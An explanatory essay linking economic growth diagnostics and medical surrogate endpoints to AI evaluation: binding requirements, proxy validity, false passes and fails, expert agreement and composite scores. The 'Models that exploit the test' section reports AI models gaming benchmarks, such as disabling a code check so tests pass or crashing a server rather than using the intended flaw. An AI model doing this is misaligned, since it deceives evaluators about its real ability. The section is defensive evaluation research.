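The side effects can be negative. For example, cutting the tariff on an imported component may help an industry that tariffs have already made too large, and leave the country worse off. Since economists can seldom predict such effects, Hausmann and his co-authors recommend starting with the largest λ, where the direct gain is most likely to outweigh them.

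Nobody can observe λ directly, so economists look for its symptoms. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, offer what they call a "mindbook", which suggests how to think about the search instead of giving step-by-step instructions. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, apply its four tests to a shortage of skilled workers:

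- **Price.** If skills are scarce relative to other inputs, employers should pay a high premium for them.
- **Relaxation.** When the supply of skills rises, investment or growth should rise too.
- **Workarounds.** Firms should be spending money to get round the shortage, for example by training workers themselves.
- **Camels and hippos.** Camels thrive in a desert and hippos do not. Industries that need few skills should likewise do better than industries that need many.

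A low level of an input does not establish that it is what limits growth, as Brazil and El Salvador show. In the 1990s both countries saved little, invested little and had poorly educated workforces, so a scorecard might have led to the same remedies for both. But in 1998 Brazil was paying a real overnight interest rate of over 30%, and its foreign debt had reached 460% of its exports. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted. Brazilian workers also earned some of the highest returns to education in the region, while returns in El Salvador were below average. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that growth was limited by a shortage of savings in Brazil and by a lack of profitable investments in El Salvador.

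El Salvador had also undergone something close to a relaxation test. Emigrants sent home much more money, which gave the country extra savings to invest. But domestic saving fell by almost as much, and total investment hardly changed. Other things in the economy were changing too, but if savings had been the binding constraint, investment would probably have risen.

Santos and Hani give a similar warning about Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, where the average worker in 2010 had 2.2 fewer years of schooling than workers elsewhere in Mexico. Workers in Chiapas earned 35.8% less than other Mexicans with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin, and differences in school quality did not explain the gap. More schooling alone would therefore probably have left much of that gap in place. The lack of schooling may even have resulted from the state's economic problems, since people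 have less reason to study where employers do not want their skills.

The tests can also mislead. A government that subsidises electricity keeps the price low even during shortages, so the economist has to estimate what firms would pay. Ruling out a constraint can be harder than confirming it, as Hausmann and Tapia found for finance after more than a decade of such studies. More than one constraint may also bind. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US foreign aid agency, wrote its *Guidelines for Conducting a Constraints Analysis* (2009) for countries seeking its grants. The guidelines suggest that analysts focus on the two to four most important binding constraints.

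### Running the tests on an AI system

Each of the four tests has a counterpart for the discharge letters.

| Test | Question for the hospital | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Which part of the work costs most to check or redo? | Regulations may require a check that the software does not need |
| Relaxation | Which help, supplied by hand, prevents the most serious errors? | The help may give away the answer |
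| Workarounds | What do staff do for the system before or after using it? | Staff may keep a habit after developers fix the fault |
| Camels and hippos | Do letters that need little of the suspected ability turn out better? | Those letters may be easier in other ways |

Staff workarounds and the time or money spent on checking are easy to look up and can suggest where to start. The relaxation test gives stronger evidence. An AI evaluator supplies the missing ability by hand, reruns the same task with nothing else changed, and sees whether the outcome improves. An economist cannot run a comparable experiment on El Salvador, because that would mean returning the country to 1990 and withholding the money emigrants sent home.

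Here are invented results for 200 letters:

| Help supplied | Letters without a serious error |
|---|---|
| None | 124 (62%) |
| Relevant records, selected by hand | 128 (64%) |
| List of current drugs, checked by a pharmacist | 176 (88%) |
| Both | 194 (97%) |

Compiling the drug list is the binding requirement, because supplying a correct list saves 52 letters. Selecting the records by hand saves only four letters on the original system, which could be chance, but it saves another 18 once the drug list is correct. An evaluator who had tested hand selection only on the original system might have permanently ruled out record-finding. Where the budget allows, it is worth supplying two kinds of help together as well as one at a time.

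The evaluator should use the same letters in every condition and run each several times, because a model's output varies between runs. One condition should add irrelevant text of similar length, because extra text can change how a model responds. The help should contain only what the ability being tested would have provided. If the pharmacist adds notes on which drugs to stop, the test no longer isolates the effect of the drug list. Even a well-run test measures the gain from a perfect drug list, and a realistic improvement to the software will probably achieve less.

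### A ration change as a relaxation test

Aid agencies unintentionally ran a relaxation test in Maela, the largest camp in Thailand for refugees from Myanmar. In July 2004 they added flour fortified with vitamins and minerals to the general ration, at 1.4 kg per adult per month, and reduced the rice, mung beans and fish. The ration's vitamin A, thiamin, riboflavin, niacin, vitamin C, iron and calcium each rose by more than 50%, while its calories fell. If a lack of calories had been limiting fetal growth, the change should not have improved it.

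In *Longer exposure to a new refugee food ration*, Carrara, Stuetz and colleagues (2017) followed births to women in two surveys, one from June 2004 and one from November 2006. They counted a baby as small for gestational age if its birth weight was below the 10th percentile for its sex and the length of the pregnancy. The table covers women who first came to the antenatal clinic in their first trimester.

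| When the new ration began | Babies | Small for gestational age |
|---|---|---|
| After the birth | 45 | 28.9% |
| Third trimester | 132 | 27.3% |
| Second trimester | 186 | 18.8% |
| First trimester | 31 | 19.4% |
| Before conception (2006 survey) | 398 | 17.3% |

The trend across the four groups from 2004 is the best evidence that the ration helped. All the women received the clinic's extra food and vitamin supplements from the first trimester, so the main difference between the groups was how long they had the new general ration. The trend was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046 after adjustment for smoking, malaria and other factors). The groups also gave birth in different months, so a seasonal change could have contributed.

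The comparison between 2004 and 2006 is weaker. Each survey was cross-sectional, enrolling women who were pregnant at one point in time, and no group kept the old ration. Between the surveys, agencies changed the type of flour and added oil to the extra food for pregnant women, which gave them more calories. The share of women who were underweight at their first clinic visit fell by 38%. Carrara and colleagues credit the better ration, but a ration with fewer calories does not obviously explain weight gain, and families may have been getting more food elsewhere. The researchers also assumed, without checking, that women ate the flour.

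The fall from 28.9% to 17.3% is a relative reduction of 40%, and the paper gives a confidence interval of 35% to 46% for it. That interval is far too narrow when one group contains only 45 babies. A standard calculation from the raw counts gives an interval from less than 1% to 64%.

The study therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that a lack of vitamins and minerals was limiting the babies' growth. It also can't show which nutrient was responsible, because at least seven increased together. To find out, agencies would have had to vary the nutrients separately.

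### How abilities combine in language models

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Law of the Weakest Link*, looked for a similar pattern in language models. Their benchmark, CrossEval, has 1,400 prompts, with 100 for each of seven abilities (English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use and handling long documents) and 100 for each of seven pairings, such as reasoning about a chart. They tested 17 models and used GPT-4o to grade the answers, giving it examples rated by people as a guide.

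In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two component abilities differed by more than three points. In 38 of these, the score on tasks combining both abilities was lower than both component scores. In the other 20, it was between them but closer to the weaker one. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored 66 out of 100 for reasoning and 62 for image recognition, but 54 on tasks that needed both.

If Liebig's law, which the paper's title suggests, held strictly, the combined score would equal the weaker component's score. Scores below both components need another explanation. The task may have two steps, either of which can fail. If the failures are independent, a system that gets the first step right 80% of the time and the second 70% of the time will get both right 56% of the time. Alternatively, the combined prompts may have been harder, since most pairings had their own prompts.

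The Spanish reasoning tasks make a fairer comparison, because Zhong and colleagues produced them by translating the reasoning prompts. On average, the models scored only 1.6 points lower on these than on the originals, and five of the 17 scored higher. Reasoning was the weaker ability in 15 models, so the result is close to what the minimum rule predicts. Good Spanish did not make up for weak reasoning, and requiring both abilities lowered scores only slightly. The much larger drops in some other pairings may be partly due to harder prompts.

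The results also depend on the grader. Combined scores clustered slightly below the weaker ability's score with GPT-4o as the grader and slightly above it with Claude. The finding that they stay close to the weaker ability's score is therefore more secure than the count of 38.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a relaxation test. They wrote instructions intended to improve one ability at a time in two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For Claude, whose image recognition was weaker than its reasoning, the results were:

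| Instructions aimed at | Image recognition | Reasoning | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | +3.7 | −1.4 | +4.6 |
| Reasoning | −1.0 | +2.9 | −3.5 |

Strengthening the better ability made the model worse at the combined task, apparently because the instructions also weakened its image recognition. The growth model allows for this kind of side effect. Across both models, one ability rose while the other fell in ten of the 18 comparisons, and the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability in nine of them.

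The gains may not carry over to new tasks, because the researchers refined the instructions using CrossEval's own results. Each score is based on 100 prompts, so some differences of a few points could also be chance. All 17 models date from 2024, so their weaknesses, such as tool use, are a poor guide to those of current systems. A newer model would need its own comparison, preferably using the same tasks with and without the second ability.

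### When abilities compensate for one another

AI developers can reasonably object that a weak ability often does no harm. A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator. A model that solves a programming task on half its attempts has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts (1 − 0.5⁴). A person can correct the model's mistakes. Refugees similarly made up for a poor ration with food from their gardens.

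This is a good reason to define requirements as conditions for the outcome and to test the whole system, including its tools and the people who work with it. An accounting system needs to produce correct totals, whether or not the model can add unaided. That does not justify using a weighted average, in which a high score can offset any low one.

Compensation has its own requirements. The calculator helps only if the model uses it and enters the right numbers. Retries help only if something can recognise a correct answer and the model does not repeat the same mistake. They come too late if the first attempt has already sent a payment. A reviewer needs enough time and information to spot the error.

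An evaluator can vary a weak ability and its supposed substitute separately to tell whether the substitute compensates for the weakness or the ability is a binding requirement. The substitute might be a tool, a reviewer or a stronger second ability.

| What brings the outcome up to its minimum | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Improving the weak ability, but not adding the substitute | The weak ability binds |
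| Adding the substitute while the ability stays weak | The substitute compensates |
| Only doing both | Both are limiting the outcome |

If either change works alone, the developer can choose the cheaper one. The test has to include the conditions in which people will use the system. For example, pharmacists might correct the letter-writing software's wrong doses on weekdays, while nobody checks the drafts on Sundays. The software's own error rate would then still be the binding requirement for patients who go home on a Sunday.

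CrossEval gives only ambiguous evidence of compensation. Llama 3.1 405B scored 48 for tool use, 69 for coding and 52 for tasks combining the two. Its coding may have made up for some of its weakness with tools, or the combined tasks may have needed tools less. Varying the two abilities on the same tasks would help separate these explanations.

The binding requirement can change after a successful repair. When Gemini 1.5 Flash received instructions aimed at image recognition, its image score rose from 57 to 63, but its reasoning score fell from 63 to 60 and became the weaker of the two. The combined score stayed at 52. Instructions aimed at reasoning raised both scores, and the combined score rose to 54.

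Growth can expose a new constraint in the same way. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues argue that its weak institutions did more harm as the economy grew. A hospital could have a similar problem if its letters improved and the pharmacists, finding fewer mistakes, began to check them less carefully. It should therefore repeat the tests when people change how they use the system, as well as when developers change the software.

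## Checking whether a proxy tracks the requirement

An evaluator who knows which requirement binds still has to measure it, and can often afford only a proxy, which may be as misleading as total niacin was in Malawi. To find out whether a proxy is good enough, the evaluator compares it with direct judgements of the requirement:

1. Write down what meeting the requirement means, in terms an expert can apply to a single case.
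2. Run the proxy on every case and separate the passes from the fails.
3. Draw a random sample from each group.
4. Ask experts to judge the sampled cases by the requirement, without telling them the proxy's results.
5. Report what share of the passes the experts rejected and what share of the fails they accepted.

A *false pass* is a case that passes the proxy but fails the requirement, and a *false fail* is a case that fails the proxy but meets the requirement.

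### Estimating false passes and false fails

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 700 of them pass an automatic test. Experts check a random 100 of the passes and reject 35, so an estimated 35% of passes are false, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 45%. About 455 of the 700 passes are then sound, with a range of about 385 to 520. If no failed output was sound, the model's success rate is about 46%, not 70%.

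The experts also judge 50 of the 300 failed outputs and accept five. At that 10% rate, the full 300 would add about 30 sound outputs.

| | Passed the test | Failed the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 455 | 30 | 485 |
| Unsound | 245 | 270 | 515 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

People often confuse two percentages from this table. Unsound outputs make up 35% of those that passed (245 of 700), which is what someone about to use a passing output needs to know. The test passed 48% of all unsound outputs (245 of 515), which is how often it misses bad work. An evaluator should give the denominator with either figure.

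The share of passes that are unsound also depends on the model. Suppose a weaker model gets only 200 of 1,000 outputs right, and the test still passes 94% of sound outputs and 48% of unsound ones. About 190 sound and 380 unsound outputs will pass, so two-thirds of the passes will be unsound. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the share measured on one model holds for another.

### Why correlation is not enough

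Evaluators often defend a proxy by showing that it correlates with the thing they care about. A correlation shows that cases with higher proxy scores tend to be better. It does not show that a change that raises the proxy will also improve the outcome. Here are invented scores for three outputs from each of two models:

| | Test scores | Mean | Expert ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50, 60, 70 | 60 | 50, 60, 70 | 60 |
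| Model B | 70, 80, 90 | 80 | 40, 50, 60 | 50 |

Within each model the correlation is perfect, because every ten extra points on the test go with ten extra points from the experts. But B has higher test scores even though A does better work. An evaluator who checked the correlation on only one model would not see that the test ranks the two models in the wrong order.

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stands in for an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. Surrogates make clinical trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

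Fleming and DeMets argue in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the outcome. Cholesterol failed this test as a surrogate for heart disease in hormone replacement therapy. The therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, but a randomised trial found that women who took oestrogen and progestin had more heart problems.

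### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they often have premature heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress these beats also prevent deaths. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms.

The investigators first tried encainide, flecainide and moricizine on the patients and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the beats subsided. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by 30 March 1989. The drugs suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients, who had all met the proxy, went on to the main comparison, in which the investigators randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

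The results after an average of ten months were:

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

The investigators stopped the part of the trial testing these two drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). Non-fatal problems such as fainting, angina and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so counting those instead of deaths would not have revealed the danger. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

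A result like this applies to the patients in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended it to patients with other conditions, such as stable coronary artery disease, without direct evidence. A proxy's failure in one population is a reason to check it in another, but does not show that it will fail there too.

### Prentice's criterion

In the same year, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition for calling a measurement a surrogate. Once doctors know how the surrogate has changed in a patient, learning which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the patient's risk. In symbols, for a surrogate S and a treatment x:

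risk of the outcome, given S and x = risk of the outcome, given S

The surrogate must also provide some information about the outcome. Under these two conditions, a treatment can affect the outcome only through the surrogate.

This rule did not hold for the heart drugs. They suppressed premature beats, which predict death. If the count of these beats had captured everything they did, patients who took the drugs should have died no more often than the others. Those patients died more often, so the drugs must have done harm that the count did not reflect.

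Prentice stresses that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the share of programming tests passed may be a fair way to compare two models if their developers never used those tests, but a poor way if a developer trained one of them to pass the tests.

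For a pass/fail test, Prentice's criterion requires that a pass from one model be as likely to be sound as a pass from another, and likewise for fails. This is demanding, and a proxy can fail the criterion and still be good enough for ranking. In the example of the weaker model above, the test passed sound work at the same rate for both models, and likewise for unsound work, but the weaker model's passes were sound much less often. The test would still have ranked the two correctly, with pass rates of 70% and 57%, but it would have shrunk a real gap of 28 points to 13.

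Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows why a single cut-off rarely satisfies the criterion. Researchers wanted to judge screening programmes by the number of advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The "advanced" category has to be broad enough that women outside it face almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening the category makes the second condition harder to meet, and Prentice suggests that researchers may need to record more than one measurement.

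Meeting the criterion in a set of data does not prove that the surrogate is sound. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the criterion ignores causes shared by the surrogate and the outcome, and these shared causes can make a misleading surrogate look valid.

Testing the criterion also requires data on the true outcome, which researchers had hoped to avoid collecting. Manyara and colleagues therefore advise trial teams to consider recording the true outcome as a secondary measure, so that later researchers can check the surrogate and look for harms. An AI evaluator can similarly have experts judge a small sample in every evaluation, including those that rely mainly on an automatic test.

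### Code that passes the tests but is not ready to use

Programming benchmarks usually score a model's code by running tests on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared those results with the judgement of human reviewers, who decided whether a project could *merge* the code, or add it to the official version of the software.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed all the original developers' tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 submissions and judged none ready to merge.

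Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers rejected all four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. Four cases are weak evidence, because the 95% interval for the share of passes that are false runs from about 40% to 100%. The reviewers also did not maintain the projects themselves.

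The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four submissions, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a typical task, so a team that wants a useful first draft might accept them. A team that wants code it can merge untouched would count all four as false passes. The false-pass share therefore depends on which requirement the evaluator wrote down at the start.

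METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study with better-qualified judges. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five AI models. The patches addressed 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI.

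Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34%, for example, into 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistent judgements.

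The adjustment has its own uncertainty, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. Maintainers accepted 68% of 47 human patches, which is compatible with a true rate of 54% to 80%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted could have an adjusted score of 43% to 63%. The method also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones.

Some maintainers objected to untidy code or to a patch that ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to measure. Others found that a patch broke other parts of the software or did not fix the problem. The tests were supposed to catch faults of this kind but missed them.

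The reasons also varied between models, and GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. This is how a proxy can favour one system over another. METR estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person:

| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
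| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last. METR had to extrapolate these times because the benchmark's tasks do not vary much in length, and it trusts only the large overall gap. The change in ranking is therefore tentative, but it justifies comparing these models more closely.

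The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the study does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but they also ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the false-pass share could be quite different for current models.

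### Models that exploit the test

A model can also pass by exploiting a flaw in the test. Hamin and Edelman describe such cases at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define *evaluation cheating* as a model exploiting a gap between what evaluators intended a task to measure and how they built it. This includes cases where the model broke no explicit rule, because the score is still misleading.

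CAISI used an AI tool to search its records of past evaluations, and people confirmed each successful case. The shares below are lower bounds because the tool may have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | What the model did | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code, in which somebody had fixed the problem | 0.1% |
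| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check in the code so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Crashed the target server without using the intended security flaw | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a known security flaw to send a server into an endless loop, but it flooded the server with random data instead. CAISI explains that the attempt passed because the grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding. Several models found the same loopholes, which suggests a single badly built task can inflate many scores.

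Cheating on SWE-bench Verified was rare in these records, but METR found that about half of the passing patches were not good enough to merge. So incomplete or careless work probably explains far more of METR's false passes than cheating does, although the two organisations tested different sets of models and counted different things.

Random sampling measures common faults well but often misses rare ones. If 0.3% of passes involved cheating, a random sample of 100 passes would have a 26% chance of containing at least one of them. Evaluators therefore need to search all the records for cheating, in addition to having experts judge a sample.

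CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, then having people check the flagged cases and refine the instructions. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solutions. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline and suggests adding hidden tests that use different values, which can catch code written to fit the visible tests. Blocking internet access could make a model look less capable than it would be in use, because it may have good reasons to go online, such as reading documentation.

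Another way to check a proxy, which needs no expert judgement, is to test models on tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, so that any pass must be false. CAISI's *Background* describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made such versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These rates do not apply to ordinary tasks, where a model can also pass by solving the task honestly.

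### Tests that reject correct work

In February 2026 OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of progress at the frontier, because of contamination and badly designed tests (Baker, *Passing tests are not enough*, 2026). Contamination means that models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

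That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every problem outside the audit was sound. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. In September 2026 its page *SWE-bench Verified* rated the benchmark "Flawed".

METR also looked for false fails and found fewer. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up, and a faulty test may still accept many correct solutions. METR did not choose its 31 patches at random, and one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%.

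False fails can make a good model look weak. If a test requires a detail that the task never mentioned, they also favor a model that has memorized the original solution from its training over one that works out a correct solution itself. False passes and false fails may also cancel out in the total. A test that wrongly passes 100 outputs and wrongly fails another 100 gives the right overall score while misjudging 200 outputs.

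### Whether the cases cover the requirement

A benchmark can pass the checks so far, which test whether it scores each case correctly, and still contain the wrong cases. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* separates several kinds of evidence for it. *Content validity* requires the cases to cover the whole quality, not only the parts that are easy to score. *Criterion validity* requires the scores to agree with an outside standard, such as how well the system performs in use. Comparing test results with expert judgements provides evidence of criterion validity, but no evidence about situations that the benchmark leaves out.

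*Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities named in connection with the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant questions, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% the reliability of performance. None concerned self-replication or evading human oversight. Even with perfect scoring, a regulator could not tell from these questions whether a model could do either.

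Test conditions can also differ from real use. Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer. In one set of experiments the paper describes, agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. It found recurring problems in how researchers define the quality they want to measure, choose the tasks and score the answers. For instance, a benchmark for "reasoning" is hard to check if its developers never define the word.

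### When experts are expensive or disagree

Automatic tests exist because expert judgement is slow and costly. At 15 minutes a case, judging all 1,000 outputs in the earlier example would take 250 hours, while judging the sample of 150 would take under 38. An even smaller sample may change a decision. If experts reject ten of the first 20 passes, the 95% interval for the share of passes that are false is about 30% to 70%, so the evaluator knows that the test badly overstates the model's success.

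Small samples are much less useful for showing that a serious fault is rare. If experts find no false passes in 100 cases, the true share could still be about 3%. The hospital that could accept at most one wrong dose per 1,000 letters would need roughly 3,000 letters without a wrong dose to support a claim that it meets that limit.

An AI judge can cover more cases, but it is another proxy, so experts have to check a sample of its decisions too. The evaluator can use the AI judge to find suspicious cases and keep a separate random sample to estimate how common they are. Adding the suspicious cases to the random sample would make the false-pass share look too high.

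Experts also disagree with one another, and the evaluator can measure by how much. Suppose two experts independently judge the same 100 passes:

| | Second expert accepts | Second expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First expert accepts | 58 | 7 |
| First expert rejects | 7 | 28 |

They agree on 86 cases, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Each accepts 65% of cases, so two people who accepted that share at random would agree 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the experts got from chance towards perfect agreement:

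κ = (0.86 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Measurement Without Validity* recommends kappa when the same two people sort every case into categories, and a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, for more complicated designs. It proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. Alpha is also about 0.69 here, so these experts would be consistent enough for exploratory work but not for a decision about deployment. The cut-offs are conventions and proposals, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.70 matters little.

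The evaluator can still use the results even though the experts disagree. Both experts rejected 28 of the 100 passes, and at least one rejected 42, so the false-pass share in the sample is between 28% and 42%, depending on who is right about the 14 disputed cases. Even at 28%, the test passes a lot of bad work. A third expert could judge just the 14 disputed cases, which would take much less work than reviewing all 100.

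The disputed cases can also show that the requirement is vague. In METR's study, the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches but rated them, on average, about 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR takes this as a sign that maintainers differ over the final details. If two experts disagree because one cares about formatting and the other only about whether the code works, the evaluator should rewrite the requirement and ask both experts to judge the cases again.

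Experts can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as two nutritionists would have been about the ration in Malawi if both had counted total niacin. Evaluators can guard against a shared mistake by including cases whose real outcome they already know, such as a patch that later caused a failure. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. The sample was deliberately chosen to include known problems, so that proportion may not hold for the field as a whole.

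## Combining several scores into one

A buyer can choose only one product, so people ask for a single number even when every individual score is sound. The formula used to combine the scores determines how much a high score can offset a low one.

Two invented systems show how much the formula for combining scores matters. System A scores 90 out of 100 on nine dimensions and 30 on the tenth. System B scores 76 on all ten. If each dimension requires at least 70, A fails on the tenth and B meets every requirement.

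### Averages, minimums and gates

The four most common ways to combine n scores are:

- **Arithmetic mean:** add the scores and divide by n.
- **Geometric mean:** multiply the scores and take the nth root.
- **Minimum:** take the lowest score.
- **Set of gates:** pass the system only if it reaches the minimum on every dimension.

The first three belong to one family, the *power mean*:

M_p = ((x_1^p + x_2^p + … + x_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

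With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Lowering p therefore makes high scores compensate less for low ones. The last column of the table shows how many points A would have to gain on one of its strong dimensions to offset losing one point on its weak dimension. For small changes, this is (90/30)^(1−p).

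| Rule | System A | System B | Points needed to offset one lost point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 84 | 76 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 80.6 | 76 | 3 |
| Harmonic mean | 75 | 76 | 9 |
| Minimum | 30 | 76 | No number is enough |
| Gates at 70 | Fail | Pass | No number is enough |

A still ranks first under the geometric mean, which penalises imbalance but does not guarantee a minimum score on any dimension. B leads by one point under the harmonic mean, but A's developer could reverse that without improving the tenth score, by raising the nine strong scores to 100. That would lift A's harmonic mean to 81.

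A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so people sometimes treat it as a gate. But if A scored 1 on the tenth dimension instead of 0, its geometric mean would be 57. The result also depends on where the scale starts. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses gets 25% right, so an evaluator might reasonably make 25 the new zero. A's scores would become 86.7 and 6.7, and B's would become 68. A's geometric mean would then be 67, just below B's, although neither system had changed. Rescaling every dimension in this way never changes which system has the higher arithmetic mean.

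The minimum and the gates both prevent high scores from compensating for a low one, but they have drawbacks. Gates give only a pass or a fail, so an evaluator who wants to rank the systems that passed needs a second rule. The minimum is sensitive to chance. If B's true ability is 76 on all ten dimensions and each test has 100 questions, its lowest score will average about 69, because at least one of the ten scores will usually fall well below 76 by chance. A system that meets every requirement could therefore appear to fail one. More questions on each dimension would reduce this problem, but adding dimensions would make it worse.

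### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) compares countries with the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income. In 2010 UNDP replaced the index's arithmetic mean with a geometric mean. Rodríguez (2010), UNDP's head of research for the Human Development Report, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. He explained that an improvement in one dimension used to count the same whatever the country's starting level, but now counts for more where that level is low.

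UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the current formula for the Human Development Index (HDI). The formula converts each indicator to an index that runs from 0 at a set minimum to 1 at a set maximum. The limits are 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, and $100 and $75,000 for income per person. Income is on a logarithmic scale because an extra dollar does less for people with higher incomes. For 2023, Benin had an index of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Their geometric mean, which the HDI uses, is 0.515, and their arithmetic mean is 0.525.

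The education index is itself an average of two indicators, and UNDP kept the arithmetic mean for it. Benin scored 0.578 for children's expected years of schooling and only 0.213 for the years adults have had. UNDP argues that letting a high score on one indicator fully offset a low score on the other seems right here, because many developing countries have poorly educated adults but are keen to get all their children into school. A geometric mean of the two indicators would have reduced Benin's HDI to 0.495. This choice of formula affects Benin's HDI about twice as much as the one UNDP changed in 2010.

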